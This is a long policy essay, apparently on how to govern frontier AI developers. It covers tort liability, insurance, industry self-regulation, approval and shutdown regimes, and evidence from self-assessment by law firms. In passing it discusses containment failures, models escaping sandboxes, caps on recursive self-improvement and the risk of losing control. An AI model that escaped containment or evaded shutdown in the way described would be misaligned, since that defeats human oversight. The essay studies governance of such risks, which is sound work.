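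Shavell's remedy for firms that sometimes escape liability is to raise the damages to *h*/*q*, the harm divided by the probability of liability. With a 70% chance of liability, a court would award about $71 billion for a $50 billion harm, which would bring the developer's expected payment back to $50 billion. But the developer would need $71 billion to pay the award in full. A company with $20 billion could pay no more than that under either award, so raising the damages would make no difference.

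### Strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed several changes to tort law to make it suitable for catastrophic AI risks. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would propose combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages, and defend liability as "the central pillar of AI governance".

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, identifies two main gaps in American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. Strict liability would close the first gap. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where whoever is responsible must pay for harm even after taking reasonable precautions. Strict liability would help a lot if developers in the example escape liability 30%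 of the time because victims can't show what a proper sandbox would have looked like, but it would do nothing if they escape because nobody can tell whose model did the damage.

Strict liability also makes a developer consider whether to do something risky at all. Under negligence, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, however many dangerous experiments it runs. Shavell explains that courts judge a firm's care but seldom ask how much of an activity it should engage in, and he lists research and development among the things they would struggle to judge. This may be the best reason to apply strict liability to frontier AI, where training a more capable model could be dangerous even if the developer takes proper care.

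Strict liability can, however, give a company that can't pay for all the harm a weaker incentive than negligence would. Suppose a court would treat the $400 million precaution as the proper standard of care. Under negligence, a developer that took it would escape liability, whereas under strict liability it would only halve the chance of an accident it must pay for. The company with $20 billion would then break even, saving 2% × $20 billion = $400 million. The company with a 70% chance of being held liable would save $700 million, so it would take the precaution. But these results depend on the court identifying the right precaution, and strict liability was appealing because it doesn't require courts to do that.

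### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He wants to add punitive damages for smaller accidents that the developer can pay for, which would "pull forward" the liability that could not be collected after a catastrophe.

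Suppose, in the invented example, that the weakness behind the $50 billion harm also causes smaller accidents, each costing $100 million. The developer has a 10% chance of one, and the $400 million precaution would cut that to 5%. A developer with $20 billion still won't take the precaution, because it saves $200 million on the large harm and only $5 million on the small one. If courts add $6 billion in punitive damages to the small accident, the precaution saves the developer another 5% × $6 billion = $300 million. The developer's total saving is then $505 million, the same as society's, and it takes the precaution.

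The punitive award is sixty times the actual damage, which shows how far the law would have to change. The scheme also needs a small accident to happen before the large one, and the two must have the same cause. Otherwise a developer can remove the small accidents and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. Suppose a $50 million fix halves the chance of small accidents and does nothing about the large one:

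| What the developer does | Spending on precautions | Expected damages | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $1,010 million | $1,010 million |
| The $400 million precaution | $400 million | $505 million | $905 million |
| The $50 million fix | $50 million | $705 million | $755 million |
| Both | $450 million | $352.5 million | $802.5 million |

The cheap fix wins. The developer has fewer accidents, its record looks better, and the chance of a $50 billion harm is still 2%.

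Weil accepts this objection in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, agreeing that companies might have strong incentives to eliminate "warning shots" without doing much about catastrophic risk. He answers that the damages formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. Punitive damages would be large for an accident that a developer could prevent only by making a catastrophe less likely, and small for one with a cheap separate fix. This is sensible in principle, but a judge or jury would have to estimate the connection between an accident that happened and a catastrophe that didn't. That is at least as hard as judging a safety case, and the court might have no expert staff of its own.

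### Compulsory insurance

If a developer can't pay for a $50 billion harm, the law could require it to buy insurance for the full amount. The insurer would charge at least the expected loss, which is $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the developer would spend $400 million on the precaution to save $500 million on the premium. But this only works if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. Otherwise, careful and careless developers pay the same premium, and the careful one saves nothing on its premium by spending the $400 million. Shavell gives the same condition, and warns that full cover may otherwise create severe moral hazard.

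Trout lists several ways insurers can learn what a firm does and influence it: monitoring, individually priced premiums, deductibles, safety conditions in the policy, and refusal to pay when the policyholder breaks those conditions. Some insurers have funded safety research or lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Trout asks whether insurers' efforts to reduce harm outweigh the increase in harm caused by the cover itself.

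He concludes that they could for frontier AI, but that this is unlikely to happen by default. The best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, which would insure only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The mandate would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the subject, though he says it did not fund his research.

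*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes an industry mutual, in which the frontier companies would insure one another. Each member would then have a financial reason to care whether its rivals' sandboxes are secure. But members might be reluctant to let rivals inspect their sandboxes, and a few companies may not have enough money between them to cover the losses. The paper discusses raising more through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster occurs. But somebody would first have to measure the risk, which would be expensive, and the developers know much more about it than the investors do.

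The paper also discusses making the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer still owes. Victims would receive more, but the bankrupt developer would lose no more than before, so the deterrent effect would depend on whether other developers could restrain it.

Compulsory insurance is itself a duty that applies before any harm occurs. A government would have to decide which models need cover and how much, and check that the policies would pay out. Weil would increase the required cover with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, so someone would have to test for those capabilities. An insurer might do the supervisor's work, perhaps better, but would need most of the same information.

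### Harm that no court can put right

The prospect of paying damages may deter a company from causing deaths even though money can't reverse them, so irreversible harm doesn't defeat liability by itself. Liability fails when the harm also destroys the defendant's ability to pay or the courts' ability to make it pay. The threat of a lawsuit can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue. Only the damages that Weil's scheme would pull forward to smaller accidents would address that risk, and they would never apply if no such accident preceded the catastrophe.

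When harm is hard to trace, Shavell's larger awards can make up for a moderate chance that the developer escapes liability, but they soon become absurdly large as that chance rises. If a developer had a 1% chance of being held liable for the $50 billion harm, the correct award would be $5 trillion, and if it had no chance, no award would be large enough. Rules that make developers keep logs could improve the odds of tracing harm, though they too would have to be in force before the accident.

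Criminal liability, which Shavell lists among the responses to judgment-proof firms, avoids one of these limits because an executive can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt. But prosecutors would still need to trace the harm and, in most cases, prove that a particular person was at fault.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes that regulation has to complement tort law, which cannot prevent all harms because it acts after the event. Supporters of liability disagree about whether it or regulation should play the larger role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce meaningful regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the core policy problem. He has a point where developers knowingly put others at risk to save money, since making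 them pay gives them a reason to stop. It is harder to see how liability could be the centrepiece for the harms that worry him most, because his proposal relies on smaller accidents as warnings of them.

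## The case for outside standards and a power to stop

Self-assessment and the threat of later penalties both leave the developer to decide, before anything goes wrong, whether a model is safe enough to keep running. A supervisor may question that decision and a court may punish it, but in most cases the developer has chosen the standard and applied it to itself. Under other proposals, outsiders would set and apply the standard, and could halt a training run, a test or a release.

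Developers told British MPs in 2026 that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. That promise can therefore mean something different at each company.

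### Why a company might not hold back alone

The usual argument for outside standards is that competition discourages companies from investing in safety. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors who would have paid for its next model. His examples are Anthropic, which gave up a safety guarantee for new models because its competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI, which cut the time it spent on testing before release.

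In an invented example, two developers are each considering three more months of testing, which would save each $100 million in expected damages. If both test, delayed sales would cost each $40 million. If only one tests, it would lose $300 million in sales to the other. The table gives the first developer's gain or loss.

| | **Its rival tests** | **Its rival doesn't test** |
|---|---|---|
| **It tests** | +$60 million | −$200 million |
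| **It doesn't test** | +$300 million | $0 |

The developer is better off not testing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so neither tests. A rule requiring both to test would leave each of them $60 million better off.

Thomas says ordinary tort law does not address this race. In principle it could, because each developer would test whatever its rival did if testing saved it more than $340 million in expected damages. But if the tests cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, they would save that much only if the developer expected to pay more than $34 billion for the disaster. Shavell's doubts about whether firms can pay and whether victims can trace the harm apply here too.

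OpenAI denies that it is in such a race. One of its executives, Tom Duff Gordon, told MPs the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The decision shows that a developer can hold back a model while its rivals carry on. But OpenAI set the standard, judged the model against it, and remains free to lower it if a rival gets ahead.

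Both companies in Thomas's examples have asked for binding rules, as one would expect from his argument. According to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative...*, OpenAI wants independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed laws that include independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development.

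But a national rule binds only the companies its government can reach. American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models, so a British law would have limited hold over them. An American law would reach more of them, but not the Chinese developers. President Trump has also made winning the race against China a top priority, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The competition argument therefore gives governments, as well as companies, a reason to wait for each other.

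### Five ways to divide the work

People who want outside control disagree about who should exercise it.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can halt work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A public regulator | The regulator, using tests that the developer must run | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| Supervised self-regulatory body | The industry's own body, subject to a public agency | The body | The body, or the agency if the body fails to act |
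| Continuous supervision | The law in broad terms and the supervisor in detail | A public team dedicated to one company | The supervisor |
| Regulatory markets | The government sets the results, and private regulators choose the methods | Competing private regulators with a government licence | The private regulator, by refusing approval |
| Opt-in certification | Private bodies that the government has certified | The same bodies | Nobody, since a developer can give up its certificate and carry on |

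### Treating a model like a new drug

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether regulation like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier AI. It defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to test a product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Under the FDA, a drug company develops a molecule, tests it on animals and then on people, and submits a massive dossier. The regulator follows the trials and decides whether the company may sell the drug. After approval, it can still demand further trials or take the drug off the market.

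The testing and the veto strengthen each other. A company that can't sell a drug without the regulator's consent will run the tests the regulator wants, and more of them than it would otherwise choose. It will also need approval for its next drug, so it has a reason to behave well even when its current products are profitable. A frontier developer would be in much the same position, because its income depends on a steady supply of new models.

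Regulators can also require approval well before release. In the United States, a company needs an approved status for a drug that is still under study. A similar law for AI could require approval before a developer connects an unreleased model to the internet, when the review could still affect the developer's choice of sandbox.

But drug approval depends on conditions that Carpenter and Ezell set out at length, and frontier AI meets only some of them:

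- **A stable product.** A drug regulator approves a particular molecule. A developer can retrain a model after approval, and users can connect it to new tools, so it may be unclear when it has become a different product.
- **Measurable risks.** Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for so long that regulators know how to look for it and estimate its probability. Nobody has a comparable list of what a frontier model might do, let alone reliable probabilities.
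- **Visible tests.** Clinics, funders and outside statisticians all take part in drug trials, so a company would struggle to hide one. A developer can test a model on its own computers and keep a bad result to itself.
- **Visible development.** Doctors and insurers make it hard to market a drug in secret. A developer's staff can use a new model for months before anyone outside hears of it.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that many separate actors help build and deploy an AI system, and that its risks may spread from one place to another. They conclude that approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically, and that governments should first experiment and learn from other kinds of AI regulation.

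Some of these gaps look easier to close than others. Regulators can identify a drug partly because the law defines it and requires companies to register it. A law could similarly require AI developers to register models and tests. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval works best in industries with few firms, which counts in favour of using it for frontier AI. The lack of good risk measurements is much harder to fix by law. If no test can show that a model is safe, the regulator must either approve models on weak evidence or refuse them all.

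### Letting rivals regulate each other

Thomas would have the industry write its own rules under government supervision, as American stockbrokers do. Every brokerage firm must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has the final say over those rules. Members can appeal penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

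For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every frontier company to join a body built from the Frontier Model Forum. This is a voluntary association to which, when Thomas wrote in April 2026, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. Thomas gives an example of how the body might handle a dangerous model:

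1. The model scores above a set mark on the body's test for biological risk.
2. The developer must run a further set of tests and submit the results before release.
3. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or may have to withhold the model.
4. If the developer releases it anyway, the body can suspend the model and impose a fine. The agency could sue if the body did nothing.

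Compulsory membership would deal directly with the race between the two developers in the invented example. They could agree on three months of testing without breaking competition law, and neither could avoid the agreement by leaving.

The rules could also change faster than legislation. Major changes would go through public comment and agency review, which the law would require the agency to finish within months. Minor ones would take effect immediately, and the agency could suspend them afterwards. Thomas counts updates to testing benchmarks as minor. But a new benchmark may determine which models need the extra tests, so a seemingly technical change could exempt a dangerous model from them before the agency has reviewed the change.

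Finance has also shown how self-regulation can go wrong. After a 1994 scandal over how dealers quoted prices, the SEC required more varied boards, with seats reserved for the public. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, whereas an AI body might have a dozen. Thomas expects a dozen to be easier to watch, since the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. He accepts, however, that a small membership concentrates power. FINRA loses little in fees when it expels one broker, but the AI body would have to punish a company that paid a large part of its budget and sat on its board.

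### Supervisors who know one company well

In the US, some public officials work full time on supervising a single large bank. In 2014, the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, had 15 to 20 such staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. These teams read daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, meet everyone from directors to business specialists, and can demand almost any document. They usually start by reviewing how the bank finds and manages its own risks, and examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or an answer looks misleading.

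At an AI company, a team like this could read the logs of a model's reasoning, ask why a manager had agreed to loosen a sandbox, and repeat a test that gave a surprising result. The broad duty that Schuett and colleagues recommend needs supervisors roughly like this, so supporters of principles and supporters of outside control partly agree. They may still differ over how readily the supervisor should halt work. Without the power to do so, the team could only object if a dangerous test began.

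Continuous supervision suits risks that can arise at any time. A regulator that grants approvals looks hardest at particular decisions, such as a release, while a permanent team can ask about a new internal use of a model in the week it starts. That matters if the developer is using the model to build its successor. Permanent teams are expensive, so a government could afford them for only a few companies, but only a few companies develop frontier AI.

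Close contact also makes this design the most vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Supervisors may gradually adopt the company's view of what is reasonable, or hope for a better-paid job there. Moving them between companies would weaken those ties, but it would also lose much of the company-specific knowledge that justifies a dedicated team.

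### Private regulators and protection from lawsuits

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete for developers' business. The government licenses these regulators and sets the results they must secure, and every developer has to hire one. The regulators choose their own methods, and competition gives them a reason to find cheaper ones. The government can revoke the licence of a regulator that does the job badly.

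Thomas objects that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to know which private regulators do their job badly, and so would repeat their work. It might need to recheck only a sample, as meat inspectors do, but it would still need staff who could run the tests. Waiting for accidents to reveal the worst regulator would defeat the purpose of regulation where one accident could be catastrophic. Private regulators may also compete by being lenient, because developers choose which one to pay.

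Under Ball's proposal, developers could choose whether to join a certified private body. Those that met its standards would get some protection from tort claims, while those that stayed out would face the courts as before. As Thomas describes this model, a serious lapse by one member could lead the government to decertify the whole body, and every member would lose its protection. Each developer would therefore want to join a body with strict rules and reliable members. Thomas doubts that this incentive would be strong in a body with few members, and suggests a minimum size.

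The reward for joining also seems weakest where the danger is greatest. Protection from lawsuits is worth a lot to a developer that expects to lose them, but a developer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe anyway, or expects nobody to trace the harm to it, gives up little by staying outside. A developer that joins has less to fear from the courts, so the private body's standards must produce the care that fear of lawsuits would have produced.

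### What California and the Commons committee would make binding

Two official reports in November 2026 combined parts of these designs. California's Government Operations Agency prepared the first, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts, including Hadfield. Its central proposal is that the state should set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed private organisations would turn those standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This is close to a regulatory market, but the state would write more of the standards and have the power to shut down dangerous models.

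If the legislature adopted the recommendations, developers within their scope would have to:

- meet the state's standards and accept independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency;
- report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, where the law now allows 15 days;
- disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and obey any cap the state sets on recursive self-improvement;
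- obey an emergency shutdown order.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the shutdown order as meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain its own system. Officials could use it against an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. California's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened.

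This would reverse the situation in the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, where the attorney general has to persuade a court before the company must change anything. But officials can only stop a danger they know about, and 48 hours is a long time if a model has already escaped. An order to the developer also could not recall a model that other people have downloaded and can run on their own machines.

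The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. Britain has no general law on frontier AI safety, and the AI Security Institute relies on companies to cooperate. The committee calls for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims. It could also pause dangerous training runs or tests, hold back or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

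Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access and report incidents and near misses. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, which would help assessments keep up with a changing product. Ministers would use technical evidence from the institute to decide which risks society should accept.

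The British regulator could pause risky training without waiting for an emergency. California's emergency order requires a much more immediate danger, although the state plan's standards and tests would apply throughout development. The plan also covers only catastrophic risk, which state law currently defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage in certain ways. Many serious break-ins would fall short of that threshold.

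Neither report has the force of law. Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for international agreement on four guardrails, including independent checks on developers, and has asked companies to be transparent in the meantime, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The committee had warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

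### Staff, capture, old standards and cost

All five designs need outsiders who understand frontier models, and the developers want to hire the same people. The Associated Press puts the budget of the US government's AI institute at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. Assigning a bank-style team of 15 to 20 people to each of five developers would take 75 to 100 people. At an invented figure of $300,000 per person per year, the teams would cost $22.5 million to $30 million a year, or two to three times the US institute's budget.

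The developers could easily pay that through fees, as brokers do, and a private body could offer market salaries. But there would still be no more experts to hire. Thomas suggests that developers lend some of their research and safety staff to the committees that write the audit rules. That may be the fastest way to get the expertise, though it gives companies more influence over the rules.

A House of Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, the Society for Computers & Law reported. Thomas replies that every arrangement carries this risk, including the current one, where companies lobby out of public view. He is right, but capture could do more damage under a single standard. When each developer writes its own policy, a rival can improve on a weak one and critics can compare the two. If the industry captures the body that writes the rules,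 weak rules apply to every developer.

A common standard may also become obsolete for every developer at once. California's report recommends drawing on national and international standards, which would save work but make the state partly dependent on other bodies to revise them. A general power to stop should stay useful for longer, because officials can use it against a danger that no standard covers. They could also misuse it more easily, so court review and the requirement to use the least restrictive measure are important.

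Small firms would find compliance harder to afford than OpenAI would. TechRadar sees this as a possible reason for OpenAI to support the rules, although OpenAI wants them to focus on the largest developers. Thomas answers that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so compliance costs would hardly keep anyone out.

That answer works only if the duties are limited to frontier companies. The Governor of California proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes requirements for major developers of advanced models. The choice between these would matter greatly to a start-up that adapts someone else's model. California's report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, to fund a public computing service with fairer access. Small companies might get cheaper computing as a result, but any that needed an audit would pay more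 for the audit.

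## What happened when law firms assessed themselves

The case for principles depends on whether firms improve their systems when they have to assess them. AI regulation is too new to provide evidence, but legal regulators have had hundreds of law firms assess themselves and compared the number of complaints before and after. Complaints fell sharply, though they don't capture problems that clients didn't notice.

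### From discipline to prevention

In *On Further Reflection*, the law professor Ted Schneyer calls the disciplinary system for American lawyers highly reactive, because it starts only when somebody files a complaint. The system took shape when most lawyers practised alone, so it focuses on individuals. In a firm, whether a lawyer misses a deadline may also depend on who supervises her and how the firm tracks its cases. Schneyer calls such arrangements a firm's "ethical infrastructure".

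The American Bar Association's 1983 model rules of conduct required partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firms had measures to keep lawyers within those rules. Many states adopted this duty, but they rarely enforce it. *Keeping Lawyers' Houses Clean* (Fortney, 2020) recalls that Schneyer once called it a "disciplinary dead letter".

He now prefers what he calls proactive, management-based regulation. Each firm names a lawyer responsible for its ethical infrastructure, and the regulator works with the firm before anything goes wrong. His model was a scheme in New South Wales, Australia.

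### How the New South Wales scheme worked

In 2001, New South Wales began to let law firms become companies with outside shareholders. Critics feared that shareholders would push lawyers to put profit ahead of their clients and the courts, so the law also made new demands on how these firms managed themselves. Fortney and Gordon (2012), in *Adopting Law Firm Management Systems to Survive and Thrive*, describe the process:

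1. The firm appoints a legal practitioner director, a fully licensed lawyer who answers for its management.
2. The director must ensure that the firm has "appropriate management systems" for meeting lawyers' professional duties. A director who fails to do so may be guilty of misconduct and can lose the right to practise.
3. Once the firm has incorporated, the regulator sends the director a self-assessment form. The covering letter asks for it back within three months and mentions the regulator's power to audit.
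4. The director rates the firm against ten objectives. The form suggests ways to meet each one but leaves the choice to the firm.
5. If the director rates the firm as compliant, the regulator writes back that it need do nothing more. If not, the regulator sends guidance, asks for confirmation that the firm has fixed the problem or a progress report, and monitors the response.

The law never defined "appropriate management systems". In 2003 the regulator invited 35 people, including practising lawyers, officials and insurers, to spend three days working out what the term should mean. They decided against prescriptive rules because firms differed too much for one system to suit them all. They started from a list of common client complaints, which later became the ten objectives. These cover negligence, communication, delay, the transfer of files, billing, conflicts of interest, record-keeping,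 compliance with undertakings and official orders, supervision, and the trust accounts that hold clients' money.

The regulator could also inspect a firm's systems, which it called a practice review. According to the Office of the Legal Services Commissioner's *2007-08 Annual Report*, a review might follow if a firm didn't return its form, rated itself below compliant or misled the Commissioner. Directors who admitted a weakness risked an inspection instead of the reassuring letter that firms usually got for claiming to comply, so they had a reason to rate their firms generously.

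The same report counts only five formal reviews of firms since January 2008, along with some less formal ones, and the regulator sent firms its questions in advance. In *The Oxford Project*, an article he wrote as Commissioner, Steve Mark nevertheless attributes the success of this helpful approach to his office's "extremely strong powers" to audit and prosecute. Those powers may have worked as a threat without being used much, but nobody measured how much the threat contributed.

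### Two-thirds fewer complaints

Parker, Gordon and Mark (2010), in *Regulating Law Firm Ethics Management*, used complaints data and the self-assessments of 620 incorporated firms to test two predictions about the scheme. One was that firms would build better systems and behave more ethically, and the other was that ritual box-ticking would replace professional judgement.

| Comparison | Complaint rate | Main doubt |
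|---|---|---|
| Incorporated firms before and after their first self-assessment | Two-thirds lower afterwards | Other things changed at the same time |
| Incorporated firms that had assessed themselves and unincorporated firms that had not | One-third as high in the incorporated firms | Better-run firms may have chosen to incorporate |
| Incorporated firms with higher and lower self-ratings | Little difference | The ratings may have been inaccurate |

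The before-and-after comparison is the most convincing, because it doesn't depend on incorporated firms being like other firms. A general decline in complaints is also unlikely to explain the drop, since written complaints about all the state's lawyers fell by only about 3% between 2006–07 and 2007–08, from 2,747 to 2,653. Parker and colleagues also report that changes that come with incorporation, such as a different mix of clients, couldn't explain the drop.

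But every incorporated firm had to take part, so there was no similar group outside the scheme to compare them with. Besides the form, the scheme included a director whose licence was at stake, a reminder about audits, advice for firms that admitted problems, and a training course. The fall in complaints reflects all of these together, so a government that copied only the form could not count on the same result.

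Complaints are also a narrow measure. Because the objectives came from a list of common complaints, firms learned from the form how to avoid much of what the study counted. Clients benefit when lawyers return their calls and explain their bills, but a firm could become much better at both while still misleading a court. The researchers accept that complaint rates reveal less about duties that clients care little about.

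The finding about self-ratings is awkward for a supervisor. On their first attempt, 62% of firms judged themselves compliant with all ten objectives, and about half of the rest reached compliance within three months. Parker and colleagues infer that the learning and change prompted by the process mattered, rather than the level a firm claimed. The ratings may also have measured confidence as much as quality, since an excellent firm and a complacent one could both claim full compliance.

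An earlier study of 200 incorporated firms, by Seamus Miller and Matthew Ward, found that firms with high self-ratings did tend to have relatively few complaints. The evidence is mixed, but the later study covered three times as many firms. If the later study is right, a regulator that uses low self-ratings to choose which firms to inspect will often pick the honest firms instead of the bad ones.

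Two of the three researchers, Gordon and Mark, worked for the regulator whose scheme they were evaluating, and Mark had proposed the self-assessment. The third, Parker, was an academic with a small university grant, and the regulator did not pay her as a consultant. They called their evaluation preliminary. Others have been less careful with the result. For example, an Illinois State Bar Association article (2016) reports that complaints against attorneys had fallen by about two-thirds since the 1990s, when the scheme did not yet exist.

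### What the firms changed

In 2012, Susan Fortney surveyed directors to find out what lay behind the fall in complaints. She invited 356 directors of incorporated firms with at least two lawyers, and 141 completed the questionnaire. They reported what their firms had done when they first assessed themselves:

- 84% reviewed their policies or procedures for delivering legal services.
- 71% revised their systems, policies or procedures.
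- 47% adopted new ones.
- 42% strengthened the firm's management.
- 29% gave more attention to ethics initiatives.

A further 27% introduced more training, according to a review of Fortney's work on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's articles. Firm size made no significant difference to most of these answers. Of the directors Fortney surveyed, 62% agreed that the process had been a learning exercise that helped their firm serve clients better, and 15% disagreed. However, 70% of directors said their firms already had management systems before they incorporated.

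Directors who took the exercise seriously were probably more likely to answer a survey about it. The Commissioner's letter introducing the study to firms may have encouraged some directors to reply and put off others. At worst, none of the 215 directors who failed to complete the questionnaire had revised anything, and the 71% would fall to about 28% of everyone invited, which is still about 100 firms.

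Miller and Ward read firms' correspondence with the regulator and found that the process had prompted 56% of firms to change their management systems. Their figure doesn't depend on who answered a survey, though firms have a strong incentive to sound diligent when writing to a regulator. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that self-assessment was mere paperwork for most firms.

It doesn't seem to have taken much of the directors' time either. Two-thirds of those in Fortney's survey spent less than 10% of their working time on ethics. Fortney and Gordon suggest that directors may have seen the systems as a management tool instead of an ethical one. They add that firms increasingly had a business reason to improve the systems, because well-managed firms attract and keep clients. This fits the most optimistic case in Coglianese and Lazer's theory, in which planning turns up improvements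 that pay for themselves.

### What happens without an obligation

Other regulators have borrowed parts of the scheme. In Canada, Nova Scotia's legal regulator began a pilot in 2016 and invited fifty firms to take part. All the participants found some value in it. About half found the online form itself useful, while the others did their real thinking when they discussed their practice with the regulator's staff in a follow-up meeting. A law that required only the form might therefore lose much of the benefit.

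Although the pilot was well received, its final report concluded that full participation would need a regulatory obligation, clear deadlines and, if necessary, consequences for firms that didn't comply. In 2019, Nova Scotia launched a programme that requires firms to assess themselves every three years.

Illinois chose a much lighter duty. Illinois Courts (2017) explains that applying for malpractice insurance makes lawyers review the risks in their practice. Uninsured lawyers miss that review, and in 2016, 41% of the state's 13,500 sole practitioners were uninsured. Since 2018, Illinois has required uninsured lawyers in private practice to complete a free four-hour online course every two years before they can renew their registration. The course covers subjects such as billing, conflicts of interest and client money, and lawyers are asked to review their own firms as part of it.

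The quizzes have no pass mark, and the law keeps everything confidential except whether the lawyer finished the course. Confidentiality may encourage honest answers, but it means the regulator can't use those answers to find firms in trouble. There seem to be no published figures on whether lawyers receive fewer complaints after taking the course. The state could find out without reading the answers, by comparing complaints against each lawyer before and after they completed it.

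Australia has meanwhile moved away from the self-assessment method it invented. Fortney reports that after several states adopted a uniform law for the legal profession, their commissioners stopped requiring every incorporated firm to assess itself and relied more on compliance audits. The best-known example of the method therefore no longer operates in its original form, though the change doesn't prove that self-assessment had failed.

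### Broad standards in England and Wales

In 2011 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, introduced a principles-based approach called outcomes-focused regulation. This departed from England's legal aid contracts, which Parker and colleagues describe as heavy-handed regulation of how publicly funded firms were managed.

*New governance regulation and lawyers* examines whether the freedom to choose their own methods led solicitors' firms to comply in substance, or whether they adopted policies on paper and carried on working as before, which sociologists call decoupling. The study is qualitative and has no equivalent of the Australian complaint rates, so it is better suited to showing how firms handled the change internally than to measuring whether clients were better off.

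Two collapses later raised doubts about the SRA's supervision. Axiom Ince closed in 2023 with more than £60 million of clients' money missing. SSB, a firm that ran no-win, no-fee claims, failed soon afterwards and left many clients with unexpected legal bills. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the SRA, commissioned independent reviews of how the SRA had handled the two firms, and both reviews were critical.

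Axiom Ince is a better argument against trusting a firm's account of itself than against broad standards, because taking clients' money is forbidden however a regulator writes its rules. In New South Wales, firms claimed to meet the objective on trust accounts more often than any other. They may well have been right, because trust accounting has detailed rules. But a low complaint rate would offer little reassurance, because clients may not notice that their money is gone until they ask for it.

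### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer's internal safety failures are more like missing trust money than unreturned phone calls. If a developer tests a model in a poorly secured sandbox, its customers have nothing to complain about, and the people most at risk are outsiders who don't know about the test. A regulator would need incident reports and whistleblowers to get the kind of information the Australian regulator got from clients.

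Even with perfect reporting, it would be hard to tell whether self-assessment was working at frontier AI developers. Parker and colleagues had 620 firms and a steady supply of complaints, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers. Suppose those developers had three serious containment failures between them in one year, assessed themselves, and had one the next. That would also be a fall of two-thirds. But if the underlying rate stayed at three a year and the failures were independent, about 20% of years would have one failure or none by chance.

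Law also has settled standards of competence. The group that met in 2003 could base its objectives on complaints the regulator already received, and an experienced lawyer who reads "conflict of interests" on a form knows what to look for. A form can remind an AI company's director of known precautions, but it is less useful for finding precautions nobody has thought of yet.

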